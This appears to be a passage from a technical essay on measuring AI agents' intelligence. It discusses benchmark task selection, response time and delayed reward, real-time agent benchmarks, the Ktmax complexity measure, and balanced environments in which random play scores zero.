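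*Atari-5* (Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter, 2022) reduced a standard set of 57 Atari games to five. It used published scores for 62 algorithms to find the five games that best predicted an algorithm's median score over the whole set. These games explained 98.4% of the variation in that score and typically predicted it to within about 10%. The choice of games mattered more than their number. A single well-chosen game explained 86.4% of the variation, while seven games from an influential earlier paper explained only 75.6%. Pong predicted almost nothing, probably because most algorithms easily reach its maximum score. Games in which many algorithms did no better than random play also predicted poorly.

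A score based on only some of the games can't always rank algorithms in the same order as a score based on all of them. Aitchison and colleagues prove this with the case of two algorithms that tie on every game but one. If the selection leaves that game out, the two appear equal even though one is better.

For language-model agents, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* proposes a filter based on item response theory that keeps only tasks with a pass rate between 30% and 70% among earlier agents. If all tasks have the same discrimination, a task in this range gives at least 84% of the maximum information about an agent whose own chance of passing matches the task's pass rate.

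The study tested the filter on agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks. In one test, it set aside all the agents that used a particular scaffold and chose tasks from the results of the others. In another, it took the agents in order of submission, each time choosing tasks from the results of earlier agents. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the agents' rankings on the selected tasks and on the full benchmark. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

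| Benchmark | What the agents do | Agents | Tasks kept | Correlation, unseen scaffold | Correlation, later agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | work in a computer terminal | 101 | 39 of 89 | 0.984 | 0.975 |
| GAIA | general assistance | 32 | 82 of 165 | 0.926 | 0.974 |
| SWE-bench Mini | fix software | 28 | 21 of 50 | 0.896 | 0.968 |
| τ-bench Airline | customer service | 26 | 28 of 50 | 0.956 | 0.945 |
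| CoreBench Hard | reproduce published research | 38 | 15 of 45 | 0.912 | 0.903 |
| Online Mind2Web | use websites | 22 | 95 of 300 | 0.909 | 0.930 |
| USACO | programming contests | 13 | 93 of 307 | not available | 0.950 |

These correlations are high partly because the selected tasks also count towards the full score. On Terminal-Bench, they make up 39 of the 89 tasks. A fairer test of the filter is to compare it with a random selection of the same size, which has the same overlap. On Terminal-Bench, the filter and random selections both had an average correlation of 0.980 across all the study's tests. The filter was more useful on Online Mind2Web, where it averaged 0.921 and random selections averaged 0.808. The worst random selection there reached only 0.543, and a tester who picks tasks at random once cannot tell whether the selection is a bad one.

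The filter checks a task's difficulty but not its discrimination. It would keep a task decided by a coin flip, because the pass rate would be about 50%, and it could also keep a task that weaker agents pass more often than stronger ones. The benchmark also needs enough tasks of medium difficulty. SciCode, the eighth benchmark in the study, had only four out of 65, and the correlation fell to 0.736.

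Bulut chooses the tasks separately for each agent. After every result, the program re-estimates the agent's ability and picks the unused task whose difficulty is closest to it. With 25 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the estimated abilities had an ordinary correlation of 0.98 with those from the full benchmark, compared with 0.95 for 25 random tasks. With ten tasks, the correlations were 0.94 for chosen tasks and 0.88 for random ones. The method assumes that all tasks discriminate equally well, which they don't. But when Bulut let discrimination vary, the abilities estimated from the full benchmark hardly changed, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.995. Over hundreds of tasks, the differences in discrimination seem to average out.

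The correlation of 0.98 partly reflects the wide range of success rates among the runs, from 0.4% to 79.2%. Even a crude test can put such different agents in roughly the right order. The 25 chosen tasks estimated an agent's success rate with an average error of 3.2 percentage points, which is too large to separate agents with similar success rates. Even the full benchmark may not separate the best agents. Bulut cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2026) that statistical tests on the results can no longer rank the leading entries.

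Aggarwal and colleagues had far fewer agents to learn from. They looked for the smallest number of tasks that kept a rank correlation of at least 0.95 when they left out each agent in turn. They needed 50 of the 295 tasks for OSWorld, with nine agents, and 52 of the 63 for OSWorld 2.0, with seven. The correlations were 0.983 and 0.964, the values that swapping one pair of adjacent agents would produce in rankings of nine and seven. With seven agents, a second swap would bring the correlation below 0.95, so the need for 52 tasks may partly reflect the small number of agents.

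Item response theory worked poorly on so little data. When Aggarwal and colleagues limited the selection to 32 OSWorld tasks, a method based on the theory misjudged agents' scores on the full benchmark by 8.1 points on average. Random selection had an error of about 6 points, and the method they adopted had an error of 4.4. Their method picks tasks whose pattern of scores across agents resembles that of the full benchmark, without estimating difficulty or discrimination.

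### New kinds of agent

All these selections rely on the results of past agents, and a new kind of agent may find different tasks hard. The selected tasks could also fail to separate new agents that are much more able than the earlier ones. Suppose that earlier agents have abilities around 0, so the tester keeps tasks with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. Two new agents with abilities of 4 and 5 would pass these tasks 98.2% and 99.3% of the time, a difference of about one percentage point. On tasks with a difficulty of 4.5, they would pass 38% and 62% of the time. But the tester would have removed those tasks, because an earlier agent of ability 0 would have passed them only about 1% of the time.

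Terminal-Bench had 50 agents at its launch and gained 51 more in three and a half months. The new agents included 17 types of scaffold that none of the first 50 had used, and the rank correlation for later agents was still 0.975. This is good evidence that a selection of tasks can still rank agents reliably as new scaffolds appear and ability improves gradually. It is weaker evidence about sudden progress, and *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* warns that large jumps in ability can make a selection out of date. The paper's other benchmarks had only two scaffolds each, so their tests of unseen scaffolds involved very little variety.

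The other studies provide less evidence about new agents. Bulut divided the runs into groups at random, and 143 of the 166 shared a model, a scaffold or both with runs used to set the difficulties. Aitchison and colleagues tested their five games on only one algorithm from outside their data, Go-Explore, which had nearly four times as long to play each game as the others. The prediction was about 12% too high, which is a good result under such different conditions. Aggarwal and colleagues chose their OSWorld tasks without any results from GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two agents that later tied at 91.6%. The selection may have caused the tie, or scores on the full set of 295 tasks might have reached a ceiling too.

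A small selection of questions or benchmarks can predict results on similar tasks but fail on different ones. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that comparisons between language models on a small selection of questions carried over well to new questions from the same test. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) used a few chosen benchmarks to predict scores on a group of benchmarks of another kind. In two collections of benchmarks, the method's choices predicted those scores no better than random choices when it had no data on that group.

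The usual safeguard is to run the full benchmark from time to time. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* recommends choosing new tasks if the rank correlation with the full benchmark falls below 0.75. That threshold seems too low, because random selections of the same size averaged 0.78 or more on seven of the paper's eight benchmarks. A tester whose selection has fallen to 0.75 would probably do better by picking tasks at random.

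## Response time and delayed reward

An environment that separates agents well can still rank them unreliably if its feedback is slow. "Immediate feedback" can mean a short response time or a short reward delay. Response time is how long the environment takes to respond to an action, and reward delay is the number of interactions between an action and the reward it causes. A chess computer may respond to each move within a second, but a player who cares only about winning gets no reward until the end of the game, perhaps forty moves later. A farmer who tries a new fertilizer waits months for the field to respond, but the reward delay is short because the first response is the harvest.

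Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's requirement that environments react immediately refers to response time, since they worry about a long wait after each action. In *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, Hernández-Orallo explains the same requirement as "no delay time computed on [the environment's] side".

Reward delay falls under a different condition, reward sensitivity. The n in this condition limits only how soon some choice must affect the rewards. Suppose every press of a button immediately earns 0.01 or 0, and the first press also decides whether a reward of 1 arrives at interaction 1,000. This environment is reward-sensitive with n = 1, although its largest reward comes 999 interactions after the press that earned it.

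### How Ktmax penalizes slow environments

Kolmogorov complexity, which sets the weights in universal intelligence, ignores running time. A 20-bit program has the same weight whether it answers in one computing step or in a trillion. Limiting the number of interactions doesn't solve this, because even ten interactions can take years if the program is slow enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore replace K with a measure they call Ktmax:

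Ktmax(μ, n) = min over p of [ l(p) + log₂ t(p, n) ]

Here p is any program that produces the environment μ, and l(p) is its length in bits. The last term, t(p, n), is the program's longest response time in the first n interactions, whatever the agent does. This time is measured in computing steps, so a faster computer doesn't change it. The paper doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, but base 2 puts both terms in bits.

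The tester then draws environments with probability 2^(−Ktmax). A response time 1,024 (2¹⁰) times longer adds 10 bits to Ktmax, which makes the environment 1,024 times less likely to be drawn. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps has a Ktmax of 20, the same as a 20-bit program that takes one step.

The minimum matters because different programs can produce the same environment. Suppose a 20-bit program recalculates everything at each interaction and needs 2²⁰ steps, while a 30-bit program stores its earlier results and needs only 2⁸. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its step count gives 40 for the first and 38 for the second, so the longer but faster program sets the environment's complexity, Ktmax, at 38.

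An environment's penalty depends on its slowest response, so one that takes 1,024 steps once and a single step every other time gets the same 10-bit penalty as one that always takes 1,024. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered using the average response time, but there are many ways to average over an endless run, and the average may not converge. The limit of n interactions keeps the longest response time finite. In their example, the output at interaction i depends on whether i is prime. Checking this takes longer as i grows, so without the limit Ktmax would be infinite and a tester could never draw this environment.

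Ktmax makes slow environments rare, while the fixed cutoff that Legg and Veness used forbids them. The anytime test also limits response time, because it picks environments only up to its current level of complexity. At level 30, the response time can't exceed 2³⁰ steps, or about a second on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. At level 40, the limit is about 18 minutes. The program's length uses up some of the bits, which lowers both figures. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect that agents will almost always perceive reactions as immediate at the levels their test will reach. That seems right for low levels, but the limit doubles with each additional bit.

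Whether a response is immediate also depends on the agent's speed. According to the paper, the environment's response time should be much shorter than the agent's own time scale. A person wouldn't notice a delay of one millisecond, but a program that acts every microsecond would spend nearly all of the test waiting.

### A ten-minute test

Suppose a test lasts 600 seconds and an agent needs one second to choose each action. If the environment responds instantly, the agent completes 600 interactions. If each response takes 59 seconds, it completes ten. With independent rewards that have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the agent's average reward is 0.041 in the first case and 0.316 in the second. Two agents whose true averages differ by 0.2 would be easy to tell apart in the fast environment but hard in the slow one.

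The loss is worse for agents that learn. An agent that needs 50 interactions to work out the pattern has 550 left to use it in the fast environment, but in the slow one the test ends long before the agent reaches 50.

A slow environment also hides differences in the agents' speed. If the environment answers at once, a second agent that needs ten seconds per action completes 60 interactions while the first completes 600. If each answer takes 59 seconds, the second completes eight and the first ten, which leaves a tester who wants speed to count with almost no evidence of the difference.

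Fixing the number of interactions instead of the time removes these distortions, but the length of the test then depends on how fast the environment responds. The first agent's 600 interactions would take ten minutes with the fast environment and ten hours with the slow one.

Recording where the time goes is useful when a test has a time limit. Aggarwal and colleagues divide the time that computer-use agents spend on a task into the agent's own time, waits that the agent requests, and the environment's processing. They also show that more reasoning doesn't always make an agent slower. In one comparison, raising the reasoning effort from low to medium improved the score from 33.6% to 57.6% and cut the mean time per task from 492 seconds to 268.

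A time limit can also penalize slow agents more than the tester intends. The anytime test gives the first environment one microsecond and each new environment 50% more time than the one before. An agent that needs a second per action can't act in the first 35 environments, so it scores 0 in each. These environments take about three seconds in total, but they count fully in the average. A ten-minute test has time for about 48 environments, so even a perfect agent of this speed would score below 0.3. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe acknowledge that slow agents will receive many zeros and that a fixed test time measures them less reliably. They also offer a version that counts interactions instead of seconds, but this version takes much longer for slow agents.

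### Rewards that come late or early

A long reward delay can make a capable learner look random even if the environment responds instantly. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and the same one is always right. A right press earns 1 and a wrong press −1, but each reward arrives 50 interactions after the press. Even an ideal learner has to guess until interaction 51, when the first reward reveals which button is right. The reward for its first informed press arrives at interaction 101. In a test of 100 interactions, its expected score is 0, the same as a random agent's. In a test of 1,000 interactions, it averages 0.9 per interaction.

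The ideal learner loses time equal to twice the delay, because it waits once for information and again for its better actions to be rewarded. Real learners lose more because they must also work out which earlier actions produced the reward (the credit assignment problem). This environment is reward-sensitive with n = 50, so setting n to half the test's length doesn't prevent the tie.

Rewards that come too early cause a different distortion. In the robot version of the button game, the reward for a correct press halves every round. Suppose a careful agent presses at random for five rounds while it learns the rule, then never makes a mistake. Its expected total reward is 0.354, compared with 0.333 for a random agent. If the reward were the same in each of 600 rounds, the careful agent would average 99.4% of the available reward and the random agent 33.3%.

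Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect most environments with a bounded total reward to give out their rewards early. Holding back a large share of the reward until late in the run usually takes a longer program, so a sample that favours short programs will mostly contain environments that reward agents early. They expect agents to become hasty, collecting what they can before the rewards run out. Hernández-Orallo adds that the first actions may become "astronomically more important than the rest", although an agent typically uses them to explore. The 2010 paper therefore drops the limit on total reward, spreads the rewards over the whole test and averages them.

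### Tasks that pay off after months

A preference for quick feedback seems to leave out some of the most important abilities, such as planning, patience and running a business. The 2010 paper cites Laird and Wray's list of requirements, in which agents live long and must balance immediate rewards against longer-term goals. If all the sampled environments rewarded every action immediately, an agent that never looked ahead could do very well.

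Separating response time from reward delay removes much of this objection. A simulation can have a long reward delay and still answer each action in seconds. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a simulated startup for 500 days. Revenue arrives on billing cycles, research takes days or weeks, and mistakes later lead to lost customers and a damaged reputation. *FM-Bench* (2026) is a management simulation with hundreds of decision points, where investments in facilities and young talent pay off over years. Researchers could not run such tests often if each simulated day took a real day. In Vending-Bench, an earlier business simulation described in *ARE* (2025), time advances only when the agent acts, and new events such as purchases arrive in a batch each simulated morning.

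Such tests can separate agents. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain et al., 2026) gave 12 language models a simulated startup with $200,000 to run for a year, over hundreds of turns. Only three models consistently ended with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average final balance, $1.27 million, followed by GLM-5 with $1.21 million.

But a long reward delay still leaves the tester with few results. A simulated year produces hundreds of actions but only one final balance, and He and colleagues ran each model only three times, so the gap of about 5% between the top two averages is weak evidence of their order. Early luck can also grow, since a company that wins a good contract in January has more money to use in February. *FM-Bench* describes early errors that compound for years. The first decisions may then dominate the score, much as they do when an environment gives most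 of its reward at the start.

### Environments that don't wait

In the 2010 paper's framework, the environment changes only after the agent acts. But traffic keeps moving while a driver or an air traffic controller thinks. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most benchmarks for web agents, text games, customer support and coding still pause the environment while the model decides.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe considered letting observations and rewards arrive whether or not the agent had acted, and counting a lack of response as a special action. They rejected the idea because someone would have to choose the interval, and a few seconds would suit humans but not other agents. Hernández-Orallo left such environments to future work for the same reason. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo note that any fixed pace excludes some agents. Plants, if they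 have any cognition, are far slower than animals, while a chimpanzee called Ayumu can memorize the positions of nine numbers in 60 milliseconds, before many people could locate even one. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose that the test search for the pace at which each agent does best, unless speed is part of the ability being tested.

Other theorists have built time into the definition of intelligence. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) defines a measure for agents that are computed by their environment and therefore subject to its limits of time and space. *A Measure of Real-Time Intelligence* (Gavane, 2014) lets the environment change at any step of the agent's computation. Under Legg and Hutter's measure, an agent that thinks for a million years before each action scores the same as one that takes the same actions immediately. Under Gavane's, the slow agent may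 act on a situation that no longer exists. Gavane proves that some agents come arbitrarily close to the maximum score, and that an agent's intelligence depends on how much it can compute in parallel. A real-time score is therefore partly a measure of hardware. That may be appropriate for choosing a system to deploy, but it makes policies harder to compare.

Benchmarks with a running clock have become more common since 2025. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (Schneider, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic mechanism, in which the environment has an update interval. If the agent has chosen an action by the end of the interval, the environment carries it out. Otherwise, the environment moves on as though the agent had done nothing. If the interval is long enough, the agent always finishes in time, and the environment in effect waits for it.

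*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) has 1,120 scenarios built around a simulated smartphone with twelve apps. The clock keeps running while the model generates text. In one of the time-sensitive tasks, the agent must message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. As the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5 increased, its scores on ordinary multi-step tasks rose from 31.9% at the minimal setting to 52.7% at low and 69.2% at high, but its scores on the time-sensitive tasks fell from 5.2% to 2.3% to 0.0% across the same settings.

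Froger and colleagues then removed the time that the models took to generate text. On the same time-sensitive tasks, GPT-5 at high effort rose from 0.0% to 34.4% and Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, reversing their order. Including generation time also produced a floor effect, with none of the 14 configurations scoring above 8.5%.

These models date from 2025, but later ones have the same difficulty. In *Gym-Anything-RT* (2026), GPT-6 Luna passed only 6.0% of the real-time tasks while the clock was running, but 29.8% when the environment paused for it. On the hardest real-time tasks, with the environment slowed to one sixty-fourth of normal speed, GPT-6 Astra passed 57% at its xHigh reasoning setting and 42% at its low one. At xHigh, it still did worse than with the environment paused.

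In *Gym-Anything-RT*, GPT-6 Luna failed 94% of the tasks at normal speed and still failed about 70% with unlimited time to respond, so pausing the clock removed only about a quarter of its failures. For Luna, this contradicts the paper's conclusion that slow responses are the main reason why frontier models fail in real time.

Schneider and colleagues distinguish logic errors, in which the agent fails by taking a bad action, from real-time errors, in which it fails because the environment changed before it acted. They trained copies of one small language model on simple games, including Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road. One copy learned with the game paused while it reasoned, another with a fixed cap on its reasoning before each action, and a third with a running clock that sped up during training. The table shows how often each copy completed a round trip across the road,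 which none had practised. The update interval is measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time.

| Training | Wins, 400-token interval | 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game paused | 49.2% | 8.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Fixed cap on reasoning | 97.2% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 24.2% |
| Running clock that speeds up | 94.6% | 91.8% | 88.3% | 69.3% |

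The first agent made no logic errors at any speed. All its losses came from real-time errors, so it would probably have won nearly every game if the game had paused until it acted. The second agent made no real-time errors, because the cap always forced it to act in time, but it often acted badly. At 400 tokens the second and third agents were nearly tied, and at 200 they were 64 points apart. The update interval therefore affects both the order of the agents and how well the game separates them.

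These results are a good argument for real-time tests, because a paused environment cannot show how well an agent decides how long to think. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025) found a similar advantage for an agent that combined quick reactions with longer planning. As the paper's games became harder and faster, this agent consistently beat agents that used only one of the two.

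The results also depend on design choices in the environment, such as what happens when the agent doesn't act in time. In Frogger, the frog stays where it is, possibly in front of a car. In *The World Won't Wait* (2026), the agent's previous control stays active, which might help a slow agent on a straight road but harm it on a bend.

*Realtime-Bench* (2026) measures frontier models' response time both in ordinary time and by the number of tokens they produce. Ordinary time depends partly on the speed of the company's servers, which may vary from day to day. Counting tokens avoids this, but the benchmark had to leave out models whose token counts aren't reported. Counting tokens also treats two models as equally fast if they use the same number of tokens, even if one produces them twice as quickly.

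In 2010, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggested dealing with this by giving an unknown agent a test that takes account of time and then one that ignores it. If the agent does very badly on the first and very well on the second, it is intelligent but slow. The comparisons in *Gaia2* and *Gym-Anything-RT* follow the same logic, with the advantage that both tests use the same tasks.

### A task in words and a score at the end

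In the 2010 paper, the agent needs frequent rewards partly because it learns from them what its task is. Today's language-model agents usually get a written instruction instead, such as a description of a software bug. They usually work through many steps before the tester grades the result, and they may never see their score. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes SWE-bench, OSWorld and several other benchmarks as judging only the final deliverable.

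A long reward delay does little harm to such an agent's learning, because the agent relies on observations rather than the reward. If it edits a program and runs the tests, it can see from the error messages within seconds whether the change worked. A short response time therefore still matters. If each test run takes an hour, an agent with a three-hour limit can try only three corrections, and a methodical agent may score no better than one that guesses.

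Written instructions do not remove the delay if the agent must still discover how its environment works. The agent in *CEO-Bench* may know that it should make money, but it has to learn which decisions lose customers from late and noisy evidence. *E-Commerce Bench* mentions two benchmarks that leave even more to discover: UltraHorizon, which hides the rules of its world from the agent, and EdgeBench, in which an agent learns from a single environment for 12 to 72 hours. In such environments, a late reward can make a good learner look random, as in the game with two buttons.

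Delayed rewards also leave the tester with less evidence. An environment that gives a reward at every interaction produces 600 rewards in 600 interactions, while three coding tasks of 200 steps each produce only three results in the same number of interactions. Each of these tasks can satisfy the definition of reward sensitivity only with n = 200, its full length.

Some benchmarks recover part of this evidence by grading the work along the way. *BizAgentBench* (2026) cites SWE-Milestone, which checks a software project at successive stages, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, which gives credit for completed subtasks. *BizAgentBench* itself checks important actions against business rules, such as a rule that someone must approve a transfer before the agent makes it. The tester can hide these grades from the agent so that grading doesn't change the task.

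However, ten such checks give less information than ten separate tasks, because an agent that misreads the instruction at the start may fail all ten. If each run passes either every check or none, the extra grades add nothing to the final result.

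## Balanced environments, where random play scores zero

To interpret an agent's score, a tester needs to know what random play would score. An agent that scores 0.6 has shown no ability if random play also scores 0.6. Balance, the last of the three conditions, requires random play to have an expected score of 0 in every environment. This excludes benevolent environments, where random play scores above 0 on average, and hostile ones, where it averages below 0.

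### Two definitions of balance

In the 2010 paper, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call an environment balanced if every reward lies between −1 and 1 and a random agent's expected total reward is 0:

E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …) = 0

According to a footnote, the total has to be 0 only in the limit, as the number of interactions goes to infinity, so it may differ from 0 after any finite number. If the running total does not converge, the authors use the average of the running totals instead. For example, rewards of 1/2, −1, 1, −1, 1 and so on give running totals that alternate between 1/2 and −1/2, which average 0.

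The definition in Hernández-Orallo's paper on testing in a fixed period of time is stricter. It requires that a random agent acting at a constant rate of r actions per second for τ seconds have an expected total reward of 0, for every r and every τ. Since some combination of r and τ produces any given number of interactions, the expected total must be 0 after every interaction, so the expected reward in each single interaction must also be 0.

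The difference matters in short tests. Suppose a random agent's expected reward is 0.5 in each of the first 100 interactions, −0.5 in each of the next 100, and 0 from then on. The environment satisfies the first definition because the gains and losses cancel. But in a ten-second test, a random agent that acts ten times a second averages 0.5, and one that acts twenty times a second averages 0. The slower agent looks better, although neither has any ability. An anytime test needs the stricter definition because the tester may stop it at any moment.

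The final score in the 2010 paper is the average reward per interaction, which can tend to 0 even if the total doesn't. If an otherwise balanced environment starts with a free reward of 1, like the first banana in the chimpanzee's game, a random agent's expected total stays at 1. Its expected average is 0.1 after ten interactions, but only 0.001 after 1,000. The paper's finite state machines may have a similar problem. Each machine must have an expected reward of 0 over an infinite random walk, but every run begins in the same state, so a random agent's expected score in a short run may still be above or below 0.

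### A game with two balls

The 2010 paper illustrates balance with a new version of the button game. The robot still has three buttons and faces three cells, but now one cell holds a white ball, another a black ball, and the third is empty. Pressing the button for the white ball's cell earns 1, the button for the black ball's cell −1, and the button for the empty cell 0. The authors don't want to punish living subjects, so −1 stands for no bananas, 0 for one banana and 1 for two.

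The environment chooses at random among four arrangements of the balls, all equally likely. The table shows what each button earns.

| Cells 1, 2 and 3 | Button 1 | Button 2 | Button 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, white, black | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| empty, black, white | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| white, empty, black | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| white, black, empty | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

A robot that always presses button 1 averages 1/2, and one that always presses button 2, or always presses button 3, averages −1/4. A random robot presses each button a third of the time, so it averages (1/2 − 1/4 − 1/4)/3 = 0. The game also meets the stricter definition, because the first reward is always 0 and every later reward has an expected value of 0 for the random robot. A robot that follows the white ball earns 1 with every press.

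The robot that always presses button 1 does well without looking at the balls because the white ball is in cell 1 half the time and the black ball never is. Balance guarantees a score of 0 only for random play, so a habit that happens to suit the environment can still earn a positive score. If all six arrangements were equally likely, both balls would appear equally often in every cell, and any robot that pressed without looking would average 0.

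An agent with a negative score isn't necessarily less able than one that scores 0. A robot that always follows the black ball scores −1, but it reads the cells as accurately as the best robot does. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) compares such an agent to someone who answers every question wrong on a true-false test, which is as hard as answering every question right. The paper treats the score and its absolute value as equally valid measures. The score measures performance, and the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its rewards in one direction, up or down.

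Whether random play scores zero also depends on which actions the tester offers. If a fourth button did the same as button 1, a random robot would average 1/8 and the game would no longer be balanced, even though the extra button would make no difference to a robot that looks at the balls.

### When the zero affects the ranking

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe require balance so that scores from different environments can be combined. But if all agents play the same environments for the same length of time, balance doesn't affect how they rank by average score.

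Suppose random play scores 0.80 in one environment and 0.20 in another. Agent A scores 0.85 and 0.60, for an average of 0.725, and agent B scores 0.95 and 0.40, for an average of 0.675. Subtracting random play's score in each environment leaves A with 0.05 and 0.40 and B with 0.15 and 0.20, so their averages become 0.225 and 0.175. Both averages fall by 0.5, and A still leads by 0.05. The same happens with any number of environments, because the subtraction lowers every agent's average by the same amount.

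The ranking can change when agents play different environments. If one agent plays only the first environment and scores 0.85, and another plays only the second and scores 0.60, the first agent has the higher score but has gained only 0.05 over random play, while the second has gained 0.40. With a maximum score of 1, the first agent has achieved a quarter of the possible gain over random play, and the second has achieved half.

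Agents may play different environments, for example because the tester draws a new random sample for each agent. Suppose random play scores 0.80 in half of all environments and 0.20 in the other half, and each agent gets its own ten. The average score of random play then varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.095. Two equally able agents could easily end up 0.1 apart because one drew more of the environments where random play scores 0.80. Balanced environments remove this source of error because random play has an expected score of zero in all of them.

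The anytime test adapts to each agent's level, so it deliberately gives agents different environments. After each environment, it multiplies the level of complexity by 1 plus half the reward, so the level rises after a positive reward and falls after a negative one. In balanced environments, the expected change in level for a random agent is 0. If random play earned 0.8, the level would grow by about 40% after each environment, rising from 1 to about 29 after ten environments, and the test would rate an agent with no ability as very capable. If rewards could not be negative, the level could never fall.

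Balance can also change the ranking when agents complete different numbers of interactions and the tester adds up their rewards. In Hernández-Orallo's example, a game has three buttons, and a correct press earns 0.1 while a wrong one earns nothing. One robot presses the first button three times a second and is right half the time. Another presses at random ten times a second and is right a third of the time. After 30 seconds, the first robot has 4.5 and the random one has 10. Subtracting 1/30 from every reward balances the game, and the totals become 1.5 and 0.

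This correction is exact only for random play. A third robot that also pressed ten times a second and was right 40% of the time would total 2 in the balanced game, beating the first robot even though the first is right more often. Dividing each total by the number of presses gives the intended order with or without balance. Hernández-Orallo's own comparison of scoring rules also shows that in balanced environments a fast but mediocre agent can still do well on total reward, but not on average reward. The 2010 paper says that without balance "a very inept but proactive/quick agent would obtain good results", but much of the protection against this comes from averaging.

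### Good and Evil

A tester can use symmetry to build environments that are balanced by design. *A (hopefully) Unbiased Universal Environment Class for Measuring Intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, 2010) introduces a class of environments with two objects, Good and Evil. The same program controls both, but Good leaves positive rewards behind it and Evil leaves negative ones. Only the agent under test can tell them apart.

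Insa Cabrera reproduces the proof that these environments are balanced. The environment places Good and Evil in random cells at the start. Every possible course of events therefore has an equally likely mirror image, in which the two objects are swapped and every reward has the opposite sign. A random agent ignores both objects, so it acts the same way in both cases. The rewards cancel, and its expected reward is 0. The proof doesn't apply to an agent that looks for Good, because it would move differently in the mirror image.

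The random start is essential, but it makes the environment fair only on average. Insa Cabrera describes a ring of cells in which Good and Evil step to the right when the agent shares a cell with either of them, and to the left otherwise. If Evil starts between the agent and Good, the agent can never catch Good, however it moves. If Good and Evil swap starting positions, the agent can never run into Evil. Half the agents would then face a far worse environment than the other half, much as with the two unmarked doors.

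The environment swaps Good and Evil from time to time so that their starting positions matter less. It waits for a random number of interactions between 1 and the number of cells to the power of the number of actions. With nine cells and five actions, this limit is 9⁵ = 59,049, so a swap would happen within the first 1,000 interactions in only about 1.7% of runs. In a short test, agents therefore need either many environments or the same starting positions.

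Other agents in the environment can also break the symmetry. Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments*, tested six agents in 100 nine-cell environments. When each agent was alone with Good and Evil, the random agent averaged 0, as expected from the theory. When all six competed together, its average fell slightly below 0, because the others took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones. Whether an environment is balanced therefore depends on which other agents are in it. Similarly, a random chess player facing a strong opponent will lose nearly every game, although the rules treat both sides almost equally.

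### Calibration with random agents

Symmetry isn't available in environments designed for another purpose, such as existing games. For these, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe propose letting random agents play repeatedly and adjusting the scores so that these agents average 0. They suggest this for about 90 games written for a competition in general game playing, in which programs receive the rules of unfamiliar games.

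If a game's rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting the average reward of random play balances the game without any rescaling, because the results always stay between −1 and 1. In the chimpanzee's original button game, random play earns 1/3 on average, so a correct press becomes worth 2/3 and a wrong one −1/3.

Estimating random play's average score may take many runs. If a win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and random play wins half the time, 2,500 games give a standard error of 0.01. An error in the estimate shifts every agent's score on that game equally, so it distorts comparisons only when agents play different games.

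The tester can subtract the average after the test or change the rewards that the agent receives during it. The choice matters if the agent can end the test, because negative rewards give it a reason to stop. Alexander and Hutter point out that nobody should walk away from a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but everybody should immediately walk away from one that always pays between −1 and 0.

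Calibration makes random play score zero in every environment, but it doesn't put other scores on a common scale. In the calibrated button game a perfect agent scores 2/3, while in the game with two balls it scores 1. If the tester divided all the rewards in the second game by 100, that game would still be balanced but would contribute almost nothing to an average over both. Similarly, the environments with Good and Evil are all balanced, but Insa Cabrera's well-informed observer scored much higher in some than in others. A common scale requires a second reference score, such as that of a human or the best possible agent.

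Balanced environments also differ in how widely scores vary. An environment with a constant reward of 0 is perfectly balanced, and all agents tie. In others, luck may cause large differences. In the game with two balls, a random robot's reward is equally likely to be 1, 0 or −1, so its average over 100 presses has a standard deviation of 0.08. A score of 0.05 would be no evidence of ability there, but strong evidence in an environment where random play always stayed within 0.01 of zero.

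### Environments with negated copies

A test as a whole can be balanced even if its individual environments aren't. One way is to pair each environment with an otherwise identical copy in which every reward has the opposite sign, so that a random agent's expected scores in the two add up to zero.

Alexander and Hutter apply this idea to universal intelligence. They allow rewards between −1 and 1 and define the dual of an environment, written μ̄, as its copy with negated rewards. The dual of an agent, π̄, acts as π would if it mistook rewards for punishments and punishments for rewards. The two definitions are linked by the equation

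V(π, μ̄) = −V(π̄, μ)

In other words, an agent earns in the copy exactly what its dual loses in the original.

The copies only cancel the originals if both have the same weight. Suppose an agent earns 1 by luck in an environment with a weight of 1/4, and −1 in a copy with a weight of 1/8. Its weighted total is 1/8 instead of 0. Alexander and Hutter therefore use a reference machine on which every program starts with one of two keywords, POS or NEG, and NEG reverses the signs of the rewards. Each environment then has the same Kolmogorov complexity as its copy, and so the same weight. Legg and Veness used a similar initial bit to reverse the rewards in their test.

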